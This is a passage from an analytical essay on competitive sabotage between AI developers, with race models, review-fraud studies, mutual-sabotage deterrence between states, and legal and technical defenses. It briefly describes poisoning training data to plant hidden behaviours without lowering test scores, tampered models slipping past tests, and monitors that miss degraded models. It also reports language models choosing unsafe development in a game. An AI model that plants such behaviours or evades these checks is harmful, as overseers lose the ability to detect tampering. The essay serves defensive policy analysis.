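The number of fake negative reviews a hotel received depended on who owned the neighboring hotel. Mayzlin and her colleagues expected small owners to cheat more, because an owner of many hotels who is caught at one damages the reputation of all of them, and the employee who would have to write the review gains little from it. They estimated that a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews on TripAdvisor than an isolated hotel, equal to about one in 20 of the roughly 120 reviews the average hotel had there. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

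In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas (2016) found a similar pattern among restaurants. They studied 316,415 Yelp reviews of 3,625 Boston-area restaurants, and measured fraud using the roughly 16% of reviews that Yelp's software had hidden as suspicious. Restaurants had more suspicious negative reviews when they faced more competition from nearby independent restaurants serving similar food, but competition from restaurants serving different food had no such effect. The diversion ratio would lead one to expect this, since a diner put off one Thai restaurant is more likely to go to another than to a steakhouse. Chain restaurants were also less likely to post fake praise of themselves.

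Neither study identifies individual culprits. Yelp's software hides some honest reviews and misses some fake ones, although Luca and Zervas found that it had hidden more reviews of businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews. In the hotel study, TripAdvisor and Expedia may have different kinds of users. That alone would not explain why the gap between the sites depends on who owns the hotel next door, but hotels with different kinds of neighbors could also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Expedia's rule raised both the cost of a fake review and the risk of being traced, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

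Still, these are ordinary businesses, and some of them evidently attack their neighbors when it is easy and hard to trace. But most of the reviews were apparently genuine, even on a site where a fake one took only a few minutes.

### What this suggests about AI developers

Publicly known cases are unrepresentative, because careless people are easier to catch. Kaye did little to hide what he had done, and Ticketmaster's staff demonstrated stolen passwords at a meeting. Attacks that shut down a network are also more likely to become known than those that make a training run slightly worse, so any list of cases would leave out a careful saboteur with a subtle method.

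For the same reason, the lack of any known sabotage between AI developers is weak evidence that none has happened. If each attempt has a 20% chance of becoming public, three attempts would all stay secret about half the time, and ten would do so about 11% of the time. If the chance is 5%, all ten would stay secret 60% of the time. Frequent, clumsy sabotage is therefore unlikely, but a few careful attempts could have stayed secret.

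Whether the risk of being caught deters sabotage depends on how the possible loss compares with the possible gain. The hotel study suggests that large companies are more restrained than small ones. A hotel chain refrains from attacking one hotel's neighbor because a scandal would hurt all its other hotels, which gain nothing from the attack. Frontier developers have far more to lose than any hotel, but a developer that earns almost all its revenue from one family of models would be risking its business for a prize that could be just as large.

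Google, Amazon and Microsoft are closer to the hotel chain, because they rent machines to thousands of companies outside the AI race. Proof that one of them had deliberately degraded a customer's service would give its other customers a reason to leave, and might count as the serious breach that lets a customer like Anthropic out of its contract. With a $100 billion spread and a 5% chance of being caught, the threat of losing the prize and another $150 billion in business would be enough to deter a cloud company level with its rival, even without a fine.

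## How sabotage changes spending on safety

A developer that loses months to sabotage can recover some of that time by spending less on safety, for example by shortening the tests before a release or moving chips from safety research to the next training run. Its rivals may change their safety spending too, because sabotage changes how close they are to the lead.

### How much safety a lead can buy

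*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has an ability to build AI and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its ability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that this AI works safely. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team's payoff is zero.

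Enmity, e, measures how bad a team considers a rival's success. At 0, the rival's success is as good as the team's own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team holds back as long as the first amount is no larger than the second, which gives the leader's best choice:

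leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The larger the lead, the more precautions the leader can take without tempting anyone to overtake it.

This model does not include sabotage, but it is easy to add. Suppose complete precautions would delay an AI model by ten months, so a four-month lead counts as 0.4, and e is 0.8. If developer A is four months ahead of developer B, A's safety is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. If B's sabotage halves the lead, A's safety falls to 25%, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The table adds other cases, assuming that both developers learn of the delay before they choose their precautions. A developer values its own safe success at 1 and its rival's at 0.2.

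| Sabotage | Lead afterward | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A by 4 months | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B delays A by 2 months | A by 2 months | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B delays A by 8 months | B by 4 months | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A delays B by 2 months | A by 6 months | 25% | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Halving A's lead leaves B worse off, because A still wins and is now more likely to cause a disaster. To gain, B has to delay A by nearly five months, which lets it overtake A and still have some time for precautions. In the last row, surprisingly, B is better off after A sabotages it. Anthropic gave a similar safety reason for restricting Fable 5, which was that slowing less careful developers makes everyone safer.

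A two-month delay is enough for B to profit if A doesn't notice it. A keeps its safety at 50% because it thinks it is four months ahead. B knows the real gap is two months and can win with safety just under 30%, which gives B a payoff of almost 0.30 instead of 0.10. The chance of a disaster rises to just over 70%. In this example, covert sabotage is therefore much more tempting than open sabotage and nearly as dangerous.

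With more developers, the effect depends on who is sabotaged. Suppose five developers have random abilities, the largest possible difference between them is ten months, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The average risk of disaster is then 83%. Removing the second-placed developer lowers it to 67%, because the leader's average lead doubles. Removing the leader leaves the risk at 83%, because the gap between second and third place is on average as large as the gap between first and second. Rivals usually have the most reason to attack the leader, so they would seldom choose the attack that improves safety.

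Sabotage could also raise enmity (e), because a developer that discovers an attack may come to see the attacker's success as a disaster in itself. This reaction is a guess, but if it raised e from 0.8 to 1, a four-month lead in the model would allow 40% safety instead of 50%.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the winnings has the opposite effect, leading developers to take more precautions. If every developer promises to give away half of its profits if it wins, to causes that each developer values at 60% as much as profits of its own, the effect on precautions is the same as lowering e from 0.8 to 0.5. Halving a four-month lead then reduces the leader's safety from 80% to 40%, so sabotage still does a lot of damage, but the leader starts out safer than it would without the promise.

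Armstrong and colleagues' simple model assumes that each team chooses its precautions once and that every precaution slows the team down. In practice, some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, and a developer can change its precautions during the race. The model's percentages illustrate the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

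Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a related idea on people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, they chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe development earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

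The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but, unlike players who finished behind, could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The result about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

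This is weak evidence. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the pattern was slightly reversed. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe is faster.

Another important difference from sabotage is that players in the experiment fell behind because of their own and their opponents' choices, whereas a saboteur sets its victim back through outside interference. Reckless players tend to get ahead of cautious ones, so it is hard to tell whether players' behavior reflects their position or their existing attitude to risk.

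Players responded more clearly to each other. A player who had chosen Safe had about 80% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If developers behave similarly, a victim that cuts corners on safety to catch up could lead its rivals to do the same, including those uninvolved in the sabotage.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) repeated the race with language models as the players. Seven models played 60 two-player records each. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time.

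The researchers also ran races with three to five players and recorded each player's position before it chose. These were the results when the instructions gave the models no particular attitude to risk:

| Model | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Alone in last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, but GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's company as having a risk-seeking executive, it instead chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues think this may be because choosing Unsafe often puts a player in the lead. The instructions mattered far more than position. Replacing the most cautious executive with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices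 by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well such players understand the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The repetition is therefore weak evidence that falling behind causes recklessness in machines or people.

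### Protection, secrecy and damaged models

The threat of sabotage can reduce safety spending even if no attack takes place. A developer that fears sabotage has to check its data, watch its staff and machines more closely, and perhaps stop renting computing power from a competitor, which can leave less money for safety. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that fully protecting AI projects would take so much time and effort that developers would become much less competitive. That argument is about attacks by states, and protection against a company should take less.

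In Armstrong and colleagues' model, time spent protecting against sabotage has the same effect as time lost to it. If A spends a month on protection and B spends none, A's lead falls from four months to three, and its safety falls from 50% to 37.5%. If both spend a month, A's lead and safety stay the same.

Developers may pay for security out of their safety budgets, since the two kinds of work need some of the same engineers, but nobody appears to have measured this. Some security work also serves safety. For example, records of who changed the training code can expose a saboteur or an employee who removes a safeguard to save time.

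A tampered model may be dangerous in itself. The experiment with 250 poisoned documents showed that an attacker can plant a hidden behavior without lowering a model's test scores. A competitor trying only to weaken a rival's model might also damage the model's safeguards by accident, since post-training teaches a model both to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests. But a weaker model can also do less harm. It is not known which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on what the saboteur damages.

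Fear of sabotage also gives developers a reason to publish less. For instance, a detailed account of how a company tests its models could help an attacker get a damaged model through those tests. If developers published less, others would have to rediscover dangers that someone had already found. This is also an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Armstrong and colleagues modelled secrecy about progress and found that races are safest when nobody knows how able any team is. With two teams whose abilities differ by at most ten months, and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if the teams know nothing and 67% if they know everything. A leader cuts its precautions when it can see a rival close behind, but has no particular reason to if it can't see its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

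### Slowing down when a rival might attack

Such an agreement became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

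In the model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the companies' full speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's increases. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means staying level with safety research.

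In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per year is the same however far ahead of safety research the leader is. By racing together instead of pacing together, both companies increase their profits faster, by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing and taking its customers. Comparing the yearly risk with these two amounts gives three outcomes:

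- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If it is between the two amounts, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle range, with g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1. The limits are then 0.5 and 1, and the average risk over a race is equivalent to a constant 0.9. A company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the first company has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its total profit is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. A company that expects its rival to race therefore does better to race from the start.

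This model does not include sabotage, so the effect of fearing it has to be inferred. In the model, a company that pauses keeps everything it has built and can return to full speed at once if its rival cheats. Sabotage would remove both protections, because the rival could damage the paused company's machines or data and then start racing, leaving the company unable to respond in time.

The closest thing to sabotage in the model is hidden progress. Suppose each company can conceal a new model from the other for six months. A company that secretly races while the other paces gains six months × (1 − 0.5), or three months of progress, before the other finds out. Sabotage that sets a rival back by three months would produce the same lead immediately. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk of disaster is moderate, the companies can keep pacing only if the concealment period is short enough.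 By the same reasoning, they could probably keep pacing only if neither could set the other back very far. When the risk is high enough, they can keep pacing no matter how long progress stays hidden, because neither wants to race even if the other does. Fear of sabotage should then matter much less.

Even a false suspicion of sabotage could end a pause. If a company's experiments fail during the pause, the cause may be bad luck or an attack by its rival. A company that assumes it was attacked may start racing again, against a rival that had kept its word.

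Sabotage could also improve safety by delaying the most advanced company while safety research continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if g is 0.5, safety research gains half a month of progress on the leader for every month the leader stands still. But the frontier stands still only until another company reaches it. If A is one month ahead and B stops it for three months, safety research has one month to catch up before B moves the frontier forward again. If A and B were level, safety research would gain no time.

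The model also assumes that safety research continues at the same speed whatever happens to the developers. But developers do much of this research on their own AI models and computers. An attack that stops a developer's computers would also stop its safety experiments, so even the month in this example is probably an overestimate.

### Mutual sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain a dangerous race, at least between states. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the other side could destroy them in return. Under MAIM, a state has a reason not to try to dominate the world by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task), because it expects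 rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centers.

Wildeford and Delaney divide the argument into four premises in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. In their version, the United States is the leader and China is the rival, but the logic would be the same if the roles were reversed.

The argument assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first can dominate everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap between countries would be large enough for that. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind, it could probably steal an American model, and its nuclear weapons might still protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small gap could grow quickly once AI systems do AI research without human help. How much states have to fear and how much a company gains by delaying a rival therefore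 both depend on whether leads grow.

China must also prefer the risk of war to American domination, and it must know that domination is coming. A missile launch is easy to see, but AI improves gradually, and an outsider may be unable to tell how capable an unreleased model is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that MAIM is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to allow inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice, and that a threat can work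 without a precise trigger.

The threat can succeed only if the United States prefers slowing down to risking war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could threaten China in return. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to attempt sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, object that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. This objection is serious if the only penalty is losing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that small, early attacks could still push a state toward less dangerous methods, and that the state would have to spend heavily on protection.

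The last premise is that both sides would settle into a stable peace with slower AI development. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires that each side can observe and sabotage the other's projects. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state, because developers can return to saved copies and spread their work over many sites. By his account, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has observed, players representing the two countries often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

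A few war games are weak evidence, since they show only what players and organizers think would happen. But if Abecassis is right, the result could be good for safety. Equal delays on both sides leave the lead unchanged, so in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader has no reason to reduce its precautions, and safety research gets more time. The result would be bad if each side hid its work to escape attack, or if one attack led to a larger one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that such a standoff would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods keep making AI easier to build, and that it could escalate to nuclear war. It says an unrestrained race carries the same danger, but does not say which is worse. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last forever either, but they want it to hold for some years, until states can agree on better ways to check on each other.

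### Would the threat restrain companies?

A state may threaten a rival partly because no court can protect it from that rival. Companies can go to court, which undermines the argument in several ways.

A threat can restrain a rival only if the rival knows about it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to say what they would attack and how they would escalate. A company that announced such a plan would give prosecutors evidence against it, so sabotage between companies would usually happen without the warning needed to deter a rival.

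Companies would also choose different targets than states would. Under MAIM, a state can avoid attack by giving up the most dangerous kind of project. But a company that sabotages others to win customers gains by delaying any strong competitor, however careful. Spending more on safety would therefore not protect a developer, unless it fell so far behind that it was no longer worth attacking. In Gürtler and Münster's tournament, players may stand still at first to avoid becoming a target. A developer that did the same might slow frontier progress a little, but it would have no reason to spend the extra time on safety.

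Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, because the attack disables the dangerous project either way. Anonymity would do more harm among companies. A developer that doesn't know who attacked it or which of its projects provoked the attack learns only that it needs more security and secrecy.

The case for sabotage as self-defense is also weaker for companies than for states. A state that faces permanent domination may have nobody to turn to, but a company that comes second can still sell its models, and it can report a reckless competitor to a regulator instead of damaging its computers. If a rival breaks an agreement to slow down, the company can lawfully punish it by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat is often enough to maintain the agreement if each company can see what the other is doing. They suggest placing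 outside evaluators inside the companies to report on models that are not yet public.

The comparison with states fits best where courts have little reach, as between American and Chinese developers. A company in that position might expect to escape punishment, and even expect its government to approve. But the target's government could easily mistake the company's attack for one by the state, and respond as if it were.

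## Laws, rules and contest design that could deter sabotage

Governments, customers and other developers can discourage sabotage by making the harm easier to notice or trace, raising the penalty, limiting the damage or reducing the reward for finishing ahead.

### Noticing the harm

Banerjee and Aarne group the defenses against tampering into infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control. They focus mainly on hidden behaviors, so some of these defenses do little against a competitor that only wants to make a rival's model worse.

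Infrastructure security limits who can change data, code and models, and keeps records that nobody can alter afterward. A developer can also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Hashes work well for a finished model, but a model in training changes constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare it with. Saving every step would help an auditor check the run later, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a serious obstacle.

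Data auditing filters out bad material and records where the rest came from. Developers can test their filters by planting examples they know to be bad. If these get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. Model auditing examines the model itself, ideally every saved copy, and its ordinary performance tests are the most likely to reveal sabotage. AI control means monitoring and restricting a model in use, in case it is compromised. This helps little against sabotage, because a model that is merely weaker does nothing that a monitor would block.

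Banerjee and Aarne leave out attacks that slow development through faults in the training software, as in the ByteDance case, although they consider such attacks quite plausible. Access limits and change records would still help, but companies resist these measures partly because they slow engineers down.

Nobody knows how well these defenses would work against a capable attacker. Banerjee and Aarne propose that government teams try to break into developers' systems while private specialists try to poison models. The specialists would work on copies of the training systems, since an attack on a real run could ruin it. These exercises would also give developers a first estimate of how much sabotage they would miss.

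### Duties to report

Some governments now require large frontier developers to describe their security and report incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, these developers must publish how they protect unreleased models from unauthorized changes or copying, by insiders as well as outsiders. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

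These laws are about public safety. In California, tampering with a model's weights generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer that lost a month to sabotage would usually not have to report it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the models and the machines they run on, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules probably cover more sabotage than the American laws do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

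These reporting duties all fall on the victim, which may have to pay a fine if it hides an attack. The same rules impose no penalty on the attacker. The reports would help deter sabotage mainly if officials compared them and noticed that several developers had suffered the same unusual failures.

### Checking what suppliers deliver

A customer who gets slow machines or poor answers knows which company supplied them, but not whether other customers get something better. Besanson and Celani propose duties, called Neutral Inference, for companies that run AI models for businesses they also compete with. The duties would apply only if customers depended on the service, had no close substitute and would find it expensive to switch.

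Such a provider would have to serve outside customers as well as it serves its own products, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would have to offer similar customers similar terms. When its model chooses among outside tools or services, the provider would also have to record which ones were eligible, which the model chose, and whether a business relationship influenced the choice.

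An auditor would check service quality by repeatedly measuring response times, errors and refused requests, comparing the provider's own products with outside customers in the same region and price tier. A gap of more than about 15% that lasted seven days would need a documented reason. Nobody would have to prove that the provider meant to harm a rival, which is usually the hardest part of such a case.

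The audit measures speed and reliability, which leaves a large gap because weakened answers can still arrive on time. To catch them, the auditor would also have to send questions with known answers, some from accounts that look like AI developers and others from accounts that look like ordinary businesses.

Neutral Inference covers finished models, not the machines that rivals rent for training. If an auditor applied the same 15% threshold to training, a supplier could slow a rival's machines by 10% without triggering it, enough to delay the rival by about a month. Slawson proposes a broader rule of "compute neutrality", which would require cloud companies to sell computing power as if they had no AI business of their own to favor.

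Either rule would probably need new legislation in the United States. Besanson and Celani point to the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*, which limits when courts can make a company deal with its competitors. The EU already imposes comparable duties on some large platforms through its Digital Markets Act.

### Telling customers about restricted answers

A simpler rule would require a provider to tell customers whenever it deliberately restricts an answer. Customers could then switch to another model before building on a bad answer. The rule would be easier to enforce because any secret restriction would break it, whatever the motive. Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5 shows that a company can keep a restriction and still disclose it.

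In their September advisory, US security agencies recommended against telling suspected copiers, because they would switch accounts. This argument is strong when the suspicion is correct, and someone who has opened thousands of fraudulent accounts has little claim to an honest answer.

When the suspicion is wrong, however, The Next Web's objection still applies, and a customer cannot appeal a decision it doesn't know about.

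A workable compromise would require developers to tell customers by default when they alter answers, and allow secrecy only for accounts with strong, documented evidence of copying. An outside auditor could review those decisions, and the developer could notify any customer it later cleared. Copiers would learn something from the rule, but they already know from the agencies' published advice that developers may alter answers.

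### Finding the culprit

When a rival is not a supplier, its own employees may be the best source of evidence. If 20 people know about a sabotage campaign and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 33%. With only five people, that chance falls to 10%, but raising each person's chance of reporting to 5% increases it to 23%. Legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers could therefore matter most for small, secretive campaigns.

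Existing whistleblower protection is uneven. California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation of that law, but commercial sabotage of a rival may be neither. The state's broader general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of other laws to the authorities. Federal trade-secret law also lets people disclose secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. None of these laws guarantees that a whistleblower will find another job in an industry with so few leading employers.

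Developers can also pool their evidence, which would help them recognize a campaign when each company alone may see only a few strange accounts. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says this can include details of data poisoning and possible attackers. Its *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged such information by February 2026 and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

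The arrangement is better suited to attacks from outside than to sabotage between members. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Forum. If one of them were the attacker, it could learn from the victim's report that the victim had noticed. Another member could also use a detailed account of a weakness to exploit it. A neutral body that received reports privately would be safer for handling sabotage between members. Banerjee and Aarne propose a government-led center that would include security agencies, developers and the cloud companies, so it would still need rules about who can see which information.

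### The antitrust problem

Competitors who share information risk breaking antitrust law, because the same conversations can help them fix prices or hold back products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to be a problem unless it included sensitive business details. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says this exception has left AI companies cautious. Information about poisoned data or copying can reveal how a company trains its models and who its customers are.

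The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have nevertheless used the Forum to share information for detecting copying, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony appears in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article supporting new legislation in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

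A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect developers that share information or help each other against listed AI security risks. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and they would need internal controls on how they used what they learned. The listed risks include theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and help with building weapons. Sabotage by an American competitor that only made a model worse would not obviously qualify.

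The bill would also protect agreements to delay AI models for security reasons, if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Such agreements are more controversial than sharing attack data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

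Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, but many wanted official guidance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Just Security's article replies that guidance would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

A group of developers could also use shared suspicions to weaken the answers their models give a competitor outside the group, and each member would benefit from the harm. Antitrust law is one of the few protections against this. An exemption limited to technical evidence of attacks would be less risky than one that let members agree on whom to refuse or slow down.

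### What US law punishes

American law is better at punishing theft and break-ins than at punishing a company that quietly makes a rival's model worse.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers damage as well as theft. It applies to anyone who intentionally damages a computer system without authorization by sending it code, and damage includes corrupting data. A competitor that broke into a rival's systems and altered its training data would clearly risk up to ten years in prison for a first offense. The law is less clear about a bribed employee who already had access. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests how the act applies to employees who tamper with models through their normal access.

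The act probably does not cover a developer that publishes false articles on its own website, because the rival's software collects them from there. It also applies poorly to a supplier that slows its own machines or weakens its own model's answers.

The Economic Espionage Act covers altering or destroying a trade secret as well as copying it. But in an ordinary commercial case, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. That is hard to show when a saboteur corrupts a training method but takes nothing. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to convert if the act is meant to benefit a foreign government.

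Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolization, could apply to a dominant supplier. Slawson illustrates this with a case in which the company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint pass with the fourth, then refused to sell its rival tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the rival's victory because a jury could conclude that the larger company had given up sales to weaken a competitor.

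Later courts have read that case narrowly. In a case against Facebook, a court required the plaintiff to show that the companies had dealt with each other before, that the defendant still sold the product to similar customers, and that it gave up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to harm competition. A cloud company that slowed a rival's machines during a shortage could usually offer another reason. A plaintiff would also have to show that the company had monopoly power or was close to getting it. Slawson puts the largest cloud company's share at 32% in 2023, well below the share courts normally require.

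A plaintiff that wins an antitrust case can recover three times its losses. If the attacker's gain equaled the victim's loss, these damages would deter an attack when the attacker had at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay them. If that chance were 5%, damages would have to be 20 times the loss.

The FTC can also act against companies that deceive customers about something important to their purchase, including by omission. This fits secretly weakened answers better than the other laws do. But a company could point to terms reserving the right to alter answers, and the FTC usually cannot impose a fine for a first violation. Customers would have to rely on state law or their contracts to sue. A competitor can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but it would have to find a misleading claim in the advertising.

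Barring a proven saboteur from government contracts could hurt it more than a fine, because the loss would grow with the value of those contracts. US agencies can already bar contractors for serious misconduct, on less proof than a criminal conviction requires. But they would be reluctant to bar one of the few companies able to supply a frontier model.

### Across borders

All these penalties weaken when the attacker is abroad. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce. It recommends trade restrictions on the accused companies first, then sanctions on the people involved and on access to computing power, and finally a freeze on dealings with those companies.

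The proposal concerns copying, but officials could use the same tools to punish sabotage. They can restrict exports to a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. They do not have to prove a crime, so a penalty could be much more likely than in court. The lower standard makes it easier to punish the wrong company. Some Chinese technology companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks of earlier restrictions. China could also retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals.

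These measures depend on a government's willingness to act. The US government has little reason to punish an American developer for harming a Chinese one, especially when its own agencies recommend altering the answers that Chinese companies receive.

### Making an attack do less damage

A developer can discourage sabotage without catching anyone by recovering quickly. Suppose an attack carries a fixed 5% chance of exposure, and an exposed attacker loses a 50% chance at a $100 billion prize spread. The attacker's expected loss is about $2.5 billion. Delaying a rival by a month gains the attacker about $10 billion, as in the earlier examples. If the rival recovers within a week, the gain is only about $2.3 billion, so the attack no longer pays, even without a fine.

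Protected copies of the data and model, spare machines, and people who can restart a run all help a developer recover from sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies of training data in several places and checking them regularly. Money spent on these precautions is not wasted if nobody attacks, because they also help after fires and ordinary mistakes.

A developer could also divide up knowledge of how it filters its data. If each team knows only part of the process, one insider has more trouble designing material to get past all the filters. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that this makes staff less productive and may produce worse filters.

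Backups are much less useful against a subtle loss of quality, because a developer that does not notice the problem has no reason to restore an earlier copy, and the earlier copies may contain the same damage.

### Making the prize smaller

A windfall clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, would reduce the reward for winning by having AI developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. If the winner gives away half the difference between its profits and the loser's, a $100 billion spread becomes $50 billion. The donations add no reason to win if every developer would support the same causes. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter equal rivals then falls from $150 billion to $75 billion.

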